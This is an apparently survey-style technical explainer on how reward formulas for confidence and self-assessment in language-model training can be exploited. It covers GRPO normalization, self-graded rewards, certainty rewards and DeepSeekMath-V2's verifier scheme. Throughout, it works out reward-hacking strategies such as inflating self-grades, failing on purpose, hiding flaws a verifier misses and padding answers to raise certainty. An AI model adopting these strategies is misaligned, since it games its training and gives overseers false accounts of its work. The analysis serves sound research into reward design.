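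The proof also assumes that the questions and their probabilities are fixed, but a language model chooses the answer that its confidence refers to. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that a truthful measure for yes-or-no events stops being truthful when a developer applies it unchanged to a forecaster's confidence in its chosen answer, and offers a corrected version. A language model could exploit the uncorrected measure by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0. Even the term for chance would then disappear, and the error would be exactly zero.

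## Proper scores distorted by the normalization step in GRPO training

A formula can pass the properness test and still reward false reports in training, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of responses before using them. One part of that rescaling can make the Brier score or the logarithmic score close to the linear formula from the first section, under which the best report is 0% or 100%.

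### From rewards to updates

In a group of G responses to the same question, GRPO subtracts the mean reward from each response's reward r. It then divides the result by the group's standard deviation, or spread, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. This gives the response's advantage:

A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training reinforces responses with a positive advantage. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, every token (a word or part of a word) in a response shares the same advantage, so training reinforces the stated confidence together with the reasoning before it.

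Suppose a model has to forecast an event that has a 70% chance of happening. It gives four forecasts, and the reward is the Brier score. All four forecasts are about the same event, so they share one outcome. The last two columns show each forecast's average advantage when the event happens 70% of the time:

| Report | Reward if it happens | Reward if it doesn't | Advantage, mean subtracted | Advantage, also divided by the spread |
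|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.36 | 0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.005 | 0.32 |
| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.025 | 0.38 |

The honest report still has the highest advantage after the subtraction. The division then gives the highest advantage to a report of 90% and leaves the honest report with a slightly negative one, so training makes honest reports rarer.

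Subtracting the mean is harmless because the other responses' rewards, which make up most of it, don't depend on what this response reports. The response's own reward has a weight of 1/G in the mean, which reduces its expected advantage to 1 − 1/G of the full value (seven eighths in a group of eight), but this factor is the same for every report.

Dividing by the spread distorts the scores because the spread depends on the outcome. In the example, it is 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't, so GRPO magnifies the rewards about three times as much when the event happens. The penalty for overconfidence, which applies when the event doesn't happen, therefore counts for only about a third as much as it should.

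### The tilted target

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, work out which report the divided rewards favour. For a large group, the update is the one that the same proper score would produce if the outcomes had different probabilities. To find these, divide each outcome's true probability by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

target for outcome k = (q_k / σ_k) / Σ_j (q_j / σ_j),

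where q_k is the true probability and σ_k is the spread (plus ε). If an event has a 60% chance, and the spread is 0.1 when it happens and 0.2 when it doesn't, the two quotients are 0.6/0.1 = 6 and 0.4/0.2 = 2. The target is 6/8, or 75%. It equals the true probability only if the spread is the same under every outcome.

The spreads depend on what the model currently reports, so the target moves during training. When reports cluster closely around some value m, the slope condition from the first section implies that, under any smooth, strictly proper score, the spread when the event doesn't happen is m/(1 − m) times the spread when it does. The target's odds are therefore the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current report. If the true chance is 60% and reports are near 60%, the target's odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. Once reports reach 69%, the target is 77%.

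The report never settles at an honest value unless the true chance, p, is exactly one half. The target is always above the current report when p is above one half, and always below it when p is below one half. In a tight group whose reports have mean m and spread s, a report of c has an advantage of about (c − m)/s if the event happens and the negative of that if it doesn't. Its expected advantage is therefore about (2p − 1)(c − m)/s, which is the linear formula apart from a constant and the scale. Switching from the Brier score to the logarithmic score doesn't help, since the division removes the difference between them.

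Ye and colleagues prove that the distortion sharpens the forecast if the likelier outcomes have smaller spreads, but can otherwise flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another. Suppose three outcomes have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and spreads of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1. The target forecast is then 38%, 46% and 15%, which gives the second outcome a higher probability than the first.

These results assume that all the responses in a group share an outcome. When a model states confidence in its own answers, some responses may be right and others wrong, and most of the spread in rewards then comes from correctness. Suppose the reward is RLCR, which adds a reward for correctness to the Brier formula, and confidences vary by about 5 percentage points around 70%. The rewards have a spread of about 0.7 if half the group is right, but only about 0.03 if every response is right, so the same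 difference in confidence counts more than twenty times as much after normalization in the all-right group. At 70% accuracy, all eight responses are right in 6% of groups and all wrong in fewer than 0.01%. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, most of the training pressure on its confidence comes from these rare all-right groups, which push it up.

### Training with and without the division

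*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) tested GRPO on forecasting questions with and without dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. It argues that the division shrinks the rare, large penalties for confident mistakes, and that a model needs those penalties to become calibrated.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, isolated the effect. They first used a task with known probabilities, made up of 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own rate of "yes" answers drawn at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they trained a table of adjustable numbers that chose one of 99 probabilities for each category. The reward was the logarithmic score.

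With standard GRPO, the model reported 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above it, as the linear formula would predict. Without the division by the spread, it was almost perfectly calibrated. Models trained with PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the spread either, were too. PPO uses a second network to estimate the expected reward, while RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group.

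They then trained Qwen 3 4B on results from an experiment that used CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to turn down about 2,000 genes, one at a time, in human cells. The model had to state the probability that turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The test used genes that were not in the training data.

| Training method | Synthetic task: calibration error | Synthetic task: accuracy | CRISPR task: calibration error | CRISPR task: accuracy |
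|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy counts a forecast as right if it is on the correct side of 50%. It hardly varies between the methods, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem. In the synthetic task, the calibration error is what one would expect from a model that always forecasts with 99% confidence and is right 75% of the time.

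The gap on the CRISPR task may overstate what a careful developer would see. The GRPO model's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, and Bereket and Leskovec tested a late version to see where training would lead. Stopping earlier would probably have given a smaller error.

They simulated the effect for the Brier score as well and found a similar bias, but trained models only on the logarithmic score. Ye and colleagues trained on both. Their system, AlphaBet, trains GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and forecast events from the betting site Polymarket. Many of the events have more than two possible outcomes. For each score, they compared two training runs that differed only in whether GRPO divided by the spread. These are the results after 39 steps, on 3,188 forecasts of events that were not in the training data:

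| Reward | Division | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model's Brier penalty was 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse. Invalid forecasts get the worst possible penalty, 2, and account for about half of the gap between the two Brier runs. The runs on the logarithmic score are better evidence, because they had almost equal numbers of invalid forecasts and the gap was just as large.

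Ye and colleagues also compared the runs using only forecasts that were valid in both. The division still made the probabilities significantly worse, but it did not significantly change how often the outcome rated most likely was correct. Most of the harm was to calibration, and the model lost little of its ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. The distortion in these runs was indeed overconfidence.

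Removing the division also has drawbacks. Ma and colleagues note that normalizing within the group makes training less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, which matters when a formula adds several rewards together. *GDPO* (2026) describes training Qwen 2.5 1.5B to use software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Averaged over five runs, 76% of responses were in the right format after training with standard GRPO and none were without the division, though accuracy was similar. The paper's remedy is to normalize each reward separately, but dividing a proper score by its own spread would bring back the tilt.

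*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) concludes that dividing by the standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. A forecast scored against a single outcome is an example of the second case, because even an honest forecast can get a low score by chance.

### When one response's reward depends on the others

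Subtracting the mean is harmless only if a response doesn't affect the rewards of the others in its group. Some formulas break this condition on purpose, for example by giving a bonus to answers that differ from the rest. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO then trains towards a different goal. Apart from scale, the expected update credits each response with its own reward minus the average reward of the others. A response can therefore gain by lowering the others' rewards, as a player in a tournament gains when rivals do badly. To maximize the group's average reward, the update would have to add the others' total reward instead of subtracting their average.

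The test used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, so its answers should vary as much as the population's do. The reward for each response was twice the share of people in that country who gave the same answer, minus the fraction of the other responses in the group that matched it. In theory this formula is sound, because the average reward is highest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the population's.

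Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question, and the reward penalizes both responses in a group of two if they match. A model that says yes 60% of the time has an average reward of 0.52, compared with 0.20 for one that always says yes. But GRPO only compares the two responses with each other. Matching responses have equal rewards, so the model doesn't change. When the responses differ, "yes" earns 1.2 and "no" earns 0.8, so training reinforces "yes". The penalty cancels in every comparison, and the model learns to always give the majority answer.

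Qwen 3.5 9B did almost exactly that. After training with groups of two, on 97% of the test questions at least 90% of its answers agreed. The squared distance between its answers and the population's rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. With groups of four or eight, it was 0.18, hardly better than the untrained model. These runs left out the division by the spread. Including it gave 0.51 with groups of two and 0.21 with groups of four, so fixing one of the two faults doesn't fix the other.

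The proposed repair, Team-GRPO, credits each response with the change it makes to the group's average reward. It reduced the distance to 0.08 with groups of two and about the same with larger groups. For a simple bonus that depends on pairs of responses, a developer can get the same expected update by raising the bonus (threefold in groups of four). No increase works with groups of two, because the bonus still cancels.

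The tournament also changes the incentives in KARL, the repair for models that collapsed into abstaining on every question. KARL's reward for abstaining depends on whether any other response in the group is right. The threshold for answering in the second section holds the other responses' rewards fixed, so it approaches 100% when almost every response is an abstention. But a right answer also lowers the reward for each abstention from +1 to −1. If seven of eight responses abstain, the one attempt scores 1.75 above the group's mean when it is right and 1.75 below when it is wrong. Under GRPO, answering is therefore better whenever the model is more than 50% sure.

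### Winner-take-all forecasting contests

Forecasting contests have a similar problem. Organisers often use a proper score for each forecast but give a prize only to the forecaster with the highest total. Lichtendahl and Winkler showed in 2007 that forecasters who care about their rank usually do best to exaggerate their forecasts.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of two competing forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening, respectively. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which that forecaster believes has a 20% chance. By reporting anything above 90%, the first forecaster would raise their estimated chance of winning to 80%. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results described a similar strategy of modelling what competitors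 would submit, then searching for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

GRPO with groups of two is this kind of contest. When the two rewards differ, dividing by their spread removes the size of the difference, so the better response always gets the same positive advantage and the worse one the same negative advantage. If the reports are 80% and 90%, the 90% report gets the positive advantage whenever the event happens, even if the event's true chance is only 80%. In larger groups, the margin between rewards still has some effect on the advantages.

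Witkowski and colleagues also examine two ways of adjusting scores that closely parallel GRPO's two steps. Subtracting the average score of the other forecasters keeps honesty the best strategy, so they design a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with that difference. Dividing by the sum of everyone's scores can make a dishonest report the better strategy. Suppose one forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance, a rival reports 100%, and each forecaster's chance of winning is their share of the total score. The first forecaster wins 71% of the time by reporting 50% and 74% of the time by reporting 80%.

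Contests sometimes favour hedging rather than exaggeration. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster who is far ahead can improve their chance of winning by moving towards the others' reports, even though this lowers their expected score. In the paper's example, a forecaster knows the more likely outcome of each event and that it has a 90% chance, while the rivals know nothing and report about 50%. With 32 or more events, the informed forecaster is more likely to win by reporting 70% than by reporting close to 90%.

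### Testing the reward that training applies

A developer therefore has to repeat the properness test on the advantages that enter the update, after every transformation of the reward. The grid from the first section also needs a set of other reports to compare each response with. For each true chance, the developer can simulate groups, apply every step of the training code, average the advantages over the outcomes, and mark the report with the highest average.

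The test should be repeated with the simulated reports clustered around different values. For an event with a 70% chance, the target is 70% when the reports cluster around 50%, so GRPO passes, but it is 84% when they cluster around 70%. A test that used only an untrained model's reports could miss this fault, because it may appear only after the model has begun to learn.

Some transformations don't change the best report. Tan and colleagues divided several of their formulas by a constant to put them on a common scale, which is safe because the constant is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

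The clipping described in the third section applies to both ends of the confidence scale and keeps the logarithmic score proper. AlphaBet's version sets a minimum of 0.001 only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, which makes the score improper. A model that is 99.95% sure of an outcome then gains on average by reporting 100%, though only by about 0.0005, because the penalty for being wrong is the same either way.

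Penalties for badly formatted answers can also weaken the effect of a proper score. Ye and colleagues prove that such a penalty doesn't change the best forecast as long as the model can follow the format, but the penalty still affects the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which GRPO divides by. Suppose 15 of 16 forecasts have rewards near −0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the last is unreadable and gets −3. That is the lowest Brier reward in AlphaBet's scheme, −2, minus a format penalty of 1. The group's standard deviation rises to about 0.58, so the differences between the readable forecasts have less than a tenth of their usual effect.

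GRPO also clips the update, which limits how much a single batch of responses can change the model. This seems to do little harm to calibration. In Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic task, the calibration error without the division was 0.005 with either a loose or a very tight limit, and 0.002 when they used each batch only once and needed no clipping.

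## Using a model's own grade as its reward

The formulas so far compare the model's report with something outside the response, such as an answer key or a reward model's score. A developer who has neither might ask the model to grade its own answer from 0 to 1 and use that grade, g, as the reward.

The dominance test shows that a grade of 1 dominates every other grade, because it earns 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, and any lower grade earns less. The best report is therefore the same for every belief, whereas under the linear formula from the first section it reveals whether the model's belief is above one half. The effort condition does not detect this problem, because an honest model would earn more for better answers. But a model that always grades itself 1 earns the same for any answer.

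### The dominance lemma

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove a version of this for multi-step tasks. *Wireheading* means tampering with the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The word goes back to experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of seeking food.

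In their setting, an agent acts, the state of the world changes, and a measurement determines a reward between 0 and 1. Task actions affect the measurement only by changing the state. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. The lemma has three assumptions:

- Some manipulating action has an expected reward of 1, the maximum, in every state.
- No task action has an expected reward above some limit r, which is below 1.
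- The manipulating action is available in every state.

By the lemma, manipulating is then better than any task action, in every state and for every γ. An agent that always manipulates earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ), and no behaviour can earn more. An agent that starts with a task action earns at most r at that step and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. Always manipulating therefore earns more by at least 1 − r, which is positive. If r is 0.8 and γ is 0.9, always manipulating earns 10 and starting with a task action earns at most 9.8.

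The second assumption can fail on easy tasks, where a model that is always right can honestly grade itself 1. The lemma also treats the task and the manipulation as alternatives, but a self-graded response contains both an answer and a grade. A good answer with a grade of 1 earns as much as nonsense with a grade of 1, so the formula favours inflated grades without favouring bad answers.

### Training models on their own grades

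Africa and Ting trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Each run cycled through 100 examples for 500 rounds. The training method, REINFORCE, makes a response more likely when its reward exceeds a running average of past rewards.

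The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model gave only an answer, and the reward was the answer's true score. In the second, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the reward was the model's own grade.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the third condition rose to about 0.95 while its true score was about 0.05. When the true score was the reward and Llama did not grade itself, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average true score, was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when the grade did not affect the reward. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward. When the grade did not affect the reward, inflation was near zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic.

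The ignored-grade condition isolates the effect of rewarding the grade. It uses the same two prompts as the self-graded condition, one for the answer and one for the grade, so merely asking for a grade can't explain the extra inflation of 0.37. Some of this extra inflation comes from worse summaries, though. If the true score in the ignored-grade condition was also about 0.20, the average grade there was about 0.75. On that assumption, rewarding the grade raised it by about 0.22 and lowered the true score by about 0.15. The comparison is weaker evidence about why the summaries got worse, because the self-graded model also lost the reward for good ones.

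When the reward ignores the grade, training neither encourages inflation nor corrects it, so the remaining inflation of 0.55 is unsurprising. ROUGE probably also exaggerates the inflation, since a good summary can share few words with the reference. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work looks less likely to be rewarded there, but ROUGE's low scores may account for part of the pattern.

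Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat doing the task and inflating the grade as two sources of reward that add up. But once the grade is 1, a right answer adds no reward. It seems more likely that right answers got higher grades early in training, which reinforced them, and that nothing later discouraged them.

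Llama's arithmetic accuracy rose near the end of its run, and chance is the simplest explanation. In the comments on *[Paper] Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the forum post announcing the results, a reader asked whether the model was starting to learn the task. The author replied that the rise was within wide error bands and didn't clearly signal a recovery. The author also guessed that once the reward stops varying, training no longer pushes on the grade, and any remaining push comes from the answer. But the answer and the grade share one reward in this experiment, so training pushes on neither when that reward equals its running average.

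Both models are small, and writing down a high number is about the simplest way to manipulate a grade. Larger models might resist doing this or find subtler ways. Africa and Ting also warn that ignoring the grade may not be enough for a model that can foresee other uses of it. Such a model might inflate its grades to win people's trust, influence whether a developer deploys it, or affect which of its responses become future training data. Their experiment doesn't test this, and checking only the reward formula would miss it. A developer can also keep the self-grade in the reward but have a separate verifier check it, as the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2 did.

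### Rewarding certainty

A developer can also compute a reward from the model's certainty without asking for a grade. Before writing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Two common rewards measure how concentrated these probabilities are, averaged over the response:

negative entropy = Σ p(v) ln p(v),

self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ ln(V p(v)),

where p(v) is the probability of token v and V is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give −1.39 and 0. Probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give −0.17 and 2.08.

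Neither formula depends on whether the answer is right, so a confident wrong answer gets a higher reward than a hesitant right one. The best strategy for a model is to be almost certain of every token, whatever the text. Self-certainty has no maximum, because it keeps growing as the probabilities of the other tokens approach zero.

Still, a model can't raise this reward just by writing a higher number. To raise it, training has to change the model's probabilities, and before training those probabilities often carry some information about which answers are right. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives two conditions for low entropy to be a useful reward: the model must already give good solutions a reasonable probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness.

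Early results were good. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics problems with self-certainty as the only reward, a method they call Intuitor. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training on the true answers. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, compared with 8.5% after training on the true mathematics answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains across several model families from rewarding low entropy.

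### Early gains and later decline

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, followed self-certainty training for 80 steps. These are the percentages of right answers:

| Model and test | Start | Step 20 | Step 40 | Step 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, MATH-500 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, GSM8K | 64.9 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 67.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, MATH-500 | 63.6 | 62.1 | 59.1 | 49.6 |
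| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, MATH-500 | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 67.0 |

Much of the early gain came from better formatting. Of 496 responses from Qwen 2.5 3B on MATH-500, 291 contained the right answer before training, but 31 of those were in the wrong format and didn't count. After 20 steps, 289 had the right answer and only one of them was in the wrong format. After 40 steps, 261 were right. (The paper's text gives 235, but its breakdown shows that this is the number of wrong answers.) The role of formatting also helps explain why the Instruct version, which already followed instructions well, gained nothing. The mathematics model kept improving, perhaps because it knew the subject well enough for its confidence to remain a good guide to whether its answers were right.

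Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 3B held its gains over two passes through the training problems. But when a fixed copy of the original model measured certainty, the model in training learned to exploit the reward. Around step 100, it learned to append an extra problem it had already solved to its answers, which raised its score and ruined its accuracy. They concluded that measuring certainty with the current model prevents this.

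That isn't a general protection. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3 1.7B with the current model's self-certainty as the reward. Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

They also construct an example in which the same reward first helps and then harms. A model starts its response with B, C or W, with probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and only C leads to a right answer. The text after B, C and W adds 0, 1 and 2 to the certainty reward. Training multiplies the three starting probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(2θ), where θ grows over time, and rescales them to add up to 1. At first, probability shifts mainly from B to C, and the chance of a right answer rises to about 52% at θ = 2.2. It then falls as W becomes more likely, reaching 11%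 at θ = 5 and continuing towards zero while certainty keeps rising. The example is artificial and leaves out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, but it shows that early gains are poor evidence of how training will turn out.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training makes a model's most likely responses even more likely. If β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and then rescales. When r is the logarithm of the starting probability, this raises that probability to the power 1 + 1/β before rescaling. Suppose a model gives a wrong response 60% of the time and a right one 40%. The right response falls to 31% with β = 1 and to 12% with β = 0.25. If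 the right response had started at 60%, it would have risen to 69% or 88%, respectively.

To test this, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, with the average log-probability of its tokens as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave. Still, training on problems it got wrong could correct its answers to two other problems.

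Code models fail in much the same way. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four certainty rewards. With low token entropy as the reward, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% at step 30 and then plateaued or declined. With self-certainty, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Training on real test results instead gave 15.4% accuracy at step 100. All four certainty rewards cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, even though they already averaged over the response's length, which He and colleagues had suggested to prevent such shortening. Certainty also rose for both correct and incorrect programs, which made it a worse guide to correctness than it was after training on test results.

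### Slowing the decline

Lu and colleagues try to delay the collapse by making the reward harder to get. They sort each response's tokens from most to least certain and compare responses in ten windows along that order, with the more certain response winning each window. A response gets a reward of 1 if it wins at least eight windows against at least three quarters of its rivals, and 0 otherwise. Training skips responses shorter than 550 tokens. In one comparison, accuracy peaked at 73.4% and ended at 72.7% with the new rule, compared with 69.7% and 62.7% with plain self-certainty. The new rule still fails the dominance test, since a wrong answer that is more certain throughout wins every window. Lu and colleagues' main runs also lasted only 115 steps. In a run that rewarded agreement with the majority answer, He and colleagues saw a collapse after about 1,000 steps even with their most stable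 settings.

Researchers have found that small training sets can avoid the collapse. Another option is to reward certainty only at the start of training. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B for one pass on self-certainty and one on true answers, and it got 67.2% on MATH-500, compared with 64.4% after two passes on true answers. Jin and colleagues found no such benefit for code. Switching to real test results after 50 steps of self-certainty gave 15.1%, about the same as using test results from the start, and switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%. A developer therefore has to switch before performance declines, but can't tell when that is from the certainty reward, because it keeps rising. Finding the peak requires at least a small set of questions with known answers.

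## Rewarding a model for grading its own proofs accurately: DeepSeekMath-V2

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek looked for a way to reward a model for grading its own proofs without teaching it to give itself full marks every time. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting language model, which writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language.

Rewarding right final answers doesn't work well for proofs, because many problems have no final answer to check and a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. DeepSeekMath-V2 therefore trains a *verifier*, a model that grades a proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound overall but has minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it is fatally flawed. The paper then trains a *generator* to write proofs, with the verifier's grade as the reward.

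When asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response, the generator tended to claim that the proof was correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could repair a proof when given outside feedback, but it didn't judge its own work as strictly as the verifier did. Its self-assessment didn't affect the reward, so it had no incentive to be that strict.

### Checking the verifier's analyses

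To train the verifier, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, generated proofs for them and had mathematicians grade a random sample of the proofs. The verifier wrote an analysis of each proof that listed any flaws, then gave a grade. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and the mathematician's.

This formula doesn't include the list of flaws. If a proof deserves 0.5 because it skips a case, a verifier could earn the full reward by giving it 0.5 and objecting to a correct step. Finding the skipped case takes more work and earns nothing extra, so the formula fails the effort test.

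To fix this, mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used the ratings to train a *meta-verifier*. It checks whether the flaws listed in an analysis exist and justify the grade, then scores the analysis 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's new reward was the old one multiplied by this score, so a right grade supported only by invented flaws received no reward. On held-out proofs, the meta-verifier's average score for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the grades stayed as accurate as before. Because the meta-verifier also supplied the reward, some of the rise may reflect analyses that score higher without being better.

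Under its instructions, the meta-verifier must also accept an analysis that reports no flaws as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. It can therefore lower the score of an honest analysis that describes a flaw badly, but only the comparison of grades penalizes a false claim that the proof is correct. Because the two scores are multiplied, that penalty removes the whole reward. If a fatally flawed proof gets a grade of 1, the score for matching the correct grade is 0, and so is the product. If the researchers had added the scores, the false claim would still have earned full marks for its analysis.

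*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also trains a verifier on the quality of its analyses, but its meta-verifier scores them by how well they agree with an expert's assessment. An analysis that misses a real flaw should then lose reward too.

### The formula

The generator now has to follow each proof with an analysis and a self-grade, in the same format that the verifier uses. If g is the self-grade, v is the verifier's grade for the proof and q is the score for the quality of the self-analysis, the reward is

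0.76v + 0.24q(1 − |g − v|).

All three scores are 0, 0.5 or 1, and a response in the wrong format earns 0. The verifier is given only the problem and the proof when it sets v, so admitting a flaw can't lower the first term.

Shao and colleagues list the incentives they expect from this formula but don't calculate them. The calculations below are therefore not theirs. When the self-analysis gets full marks, the rewards are:

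| Verifier's grade | Self-grade 1 | Self-grade 0.5 | Self-grade 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

### Admitting a known flaw

Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw that the generator can detect and the verifier will find. The generator earns up to 0.24 for reporting the flaw, depending on how well its analysis describes it, and 0 for claiming that the proof is correct.

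The incentive to self-grade honestly is weaker when the proof has a minor flaw. The proof itself contributes 0.38 to the reward, and an honest self-grade of 0.5 adds at most 0.24. A self-grade of 1 still adds 0.12, because it is only half a point off and an analysis that reports no flaws passes the second check. If the honest analysis gets only half marks on that check, it also adds 0.12, and the model gains nothing by being honest.

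The comparison also depends on how often the verifier catches the flaw. If it catches a certain fatal flaw with probability d and otherwise gives the proof a grade of 1, a well-described admission earns an average of 0.24d from the second term, and concealment earns 0.24(1 − d). Concealment earns more for any flaw that the verifier misses more than half the time. The formula rewards accurate prediction of the verifier's grade, which is the same as honesty only when the verifier is right.

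### Reporting doubt

The generator often can't predict its proof's grade with certainty. Suppose the proof has a 60% chance of a grade of 1 and a 40% chance of a grade of 0. If the analysis gets full marks in every case, a self-grade of 1 has an expected match of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a self-grade of 0.5 and 0.4 for a self-grade of 0. The generator therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving itself a 1. This is the median result from the first section, and it means a proof with a 51% chance of being perfect gets the same self-grade as one with a 99% chance.

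With a squared penalty, the best self-grade would instead be 0.5, which has an expected match of 0.75, compared with 0.6 for a self-grade of 1. But 0.5 isn't an honest report of this doubt either, because the rubric reserves that grade for proofs with minor errors, and this proof has either no errors or a fatal one. No single grade can express that the proof is probably perfect but possibly worthless. A developer who wanted that information could ask for a probability for each grade and use a proper scoring rule.

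The second check further increases the incentive to claim success. To give itself less than full marks, the generator normally has to name a flaw. If the proof is perfect, that flaw doesn't exist and the analysis scores 0. In the example, a self-grade of 0.5 then scores 0 in the 60% of cases where the proof is perfect, and its expected score falls to at most 0.2, or 0.3 with the squared penalty. Squaring the distance would therefore not be enough to make the generator report its uncertainty.

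For a proof that is either perfect, with probability p, or fatally flawed, claiming success earns p from the self-grading part (before the weight of 0.24), and admitting failure earns (1 − p)q, where q is now the average quality score of the admission when the proof is in fact flawed. Claiming success is better when

p > q / (1 + q).

If the generator's analyses are perfect, its expected reward is highest when it claims success whenever p is above 50%. If it tends to describe suspected flaws imprecisely, so that q averages 0.5, that threshold drops to 33%.

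### Failing on purpose

As with the Brier score, the generator could make its self-assessment accurate by failing on purpose. An empty or plainly broken proof earns 0.24 if the generator grades it as worthless.

Let α be the weight on the proof and β the weight on the self-grade. If the proof gets a grade of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the analysis is always flawless, the best self-grade gives an expected reward of

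αp + β × max(p, 1 − p).

The expected reward rises with p, the chance of success, at a rate of α − β below p = 0.5 and α + β above it. The formula therefore meets the effort condition exactly when α is larger than β. With α = 0.76 and β = 0.24, even a 10% chance of success gives an expected reward of 0.29, compared with 0.24 for failing on purpose. If the weights were swapped, failing on purpose would give a higher expected reward than trying for any p below 76%.

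This assumes that the generator can describe an honest failure as well as a deliberate one, but real attempts at hard problems tend to fail in subtler ways. If the analysis of a failed attempt averages half marks, an attempt with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of only 0.18, and deliberate failure is better up to a chance of about 19%. Above 24%, an attempt is better whatever the quality of the analyses, because the generator can simply claim success. Partial credit also favors an attempt, since a proof with minor errors earns at least 0.38. On very hard problems, the generator might still learn to give up and say so, which is honest but could stop the model from improving.

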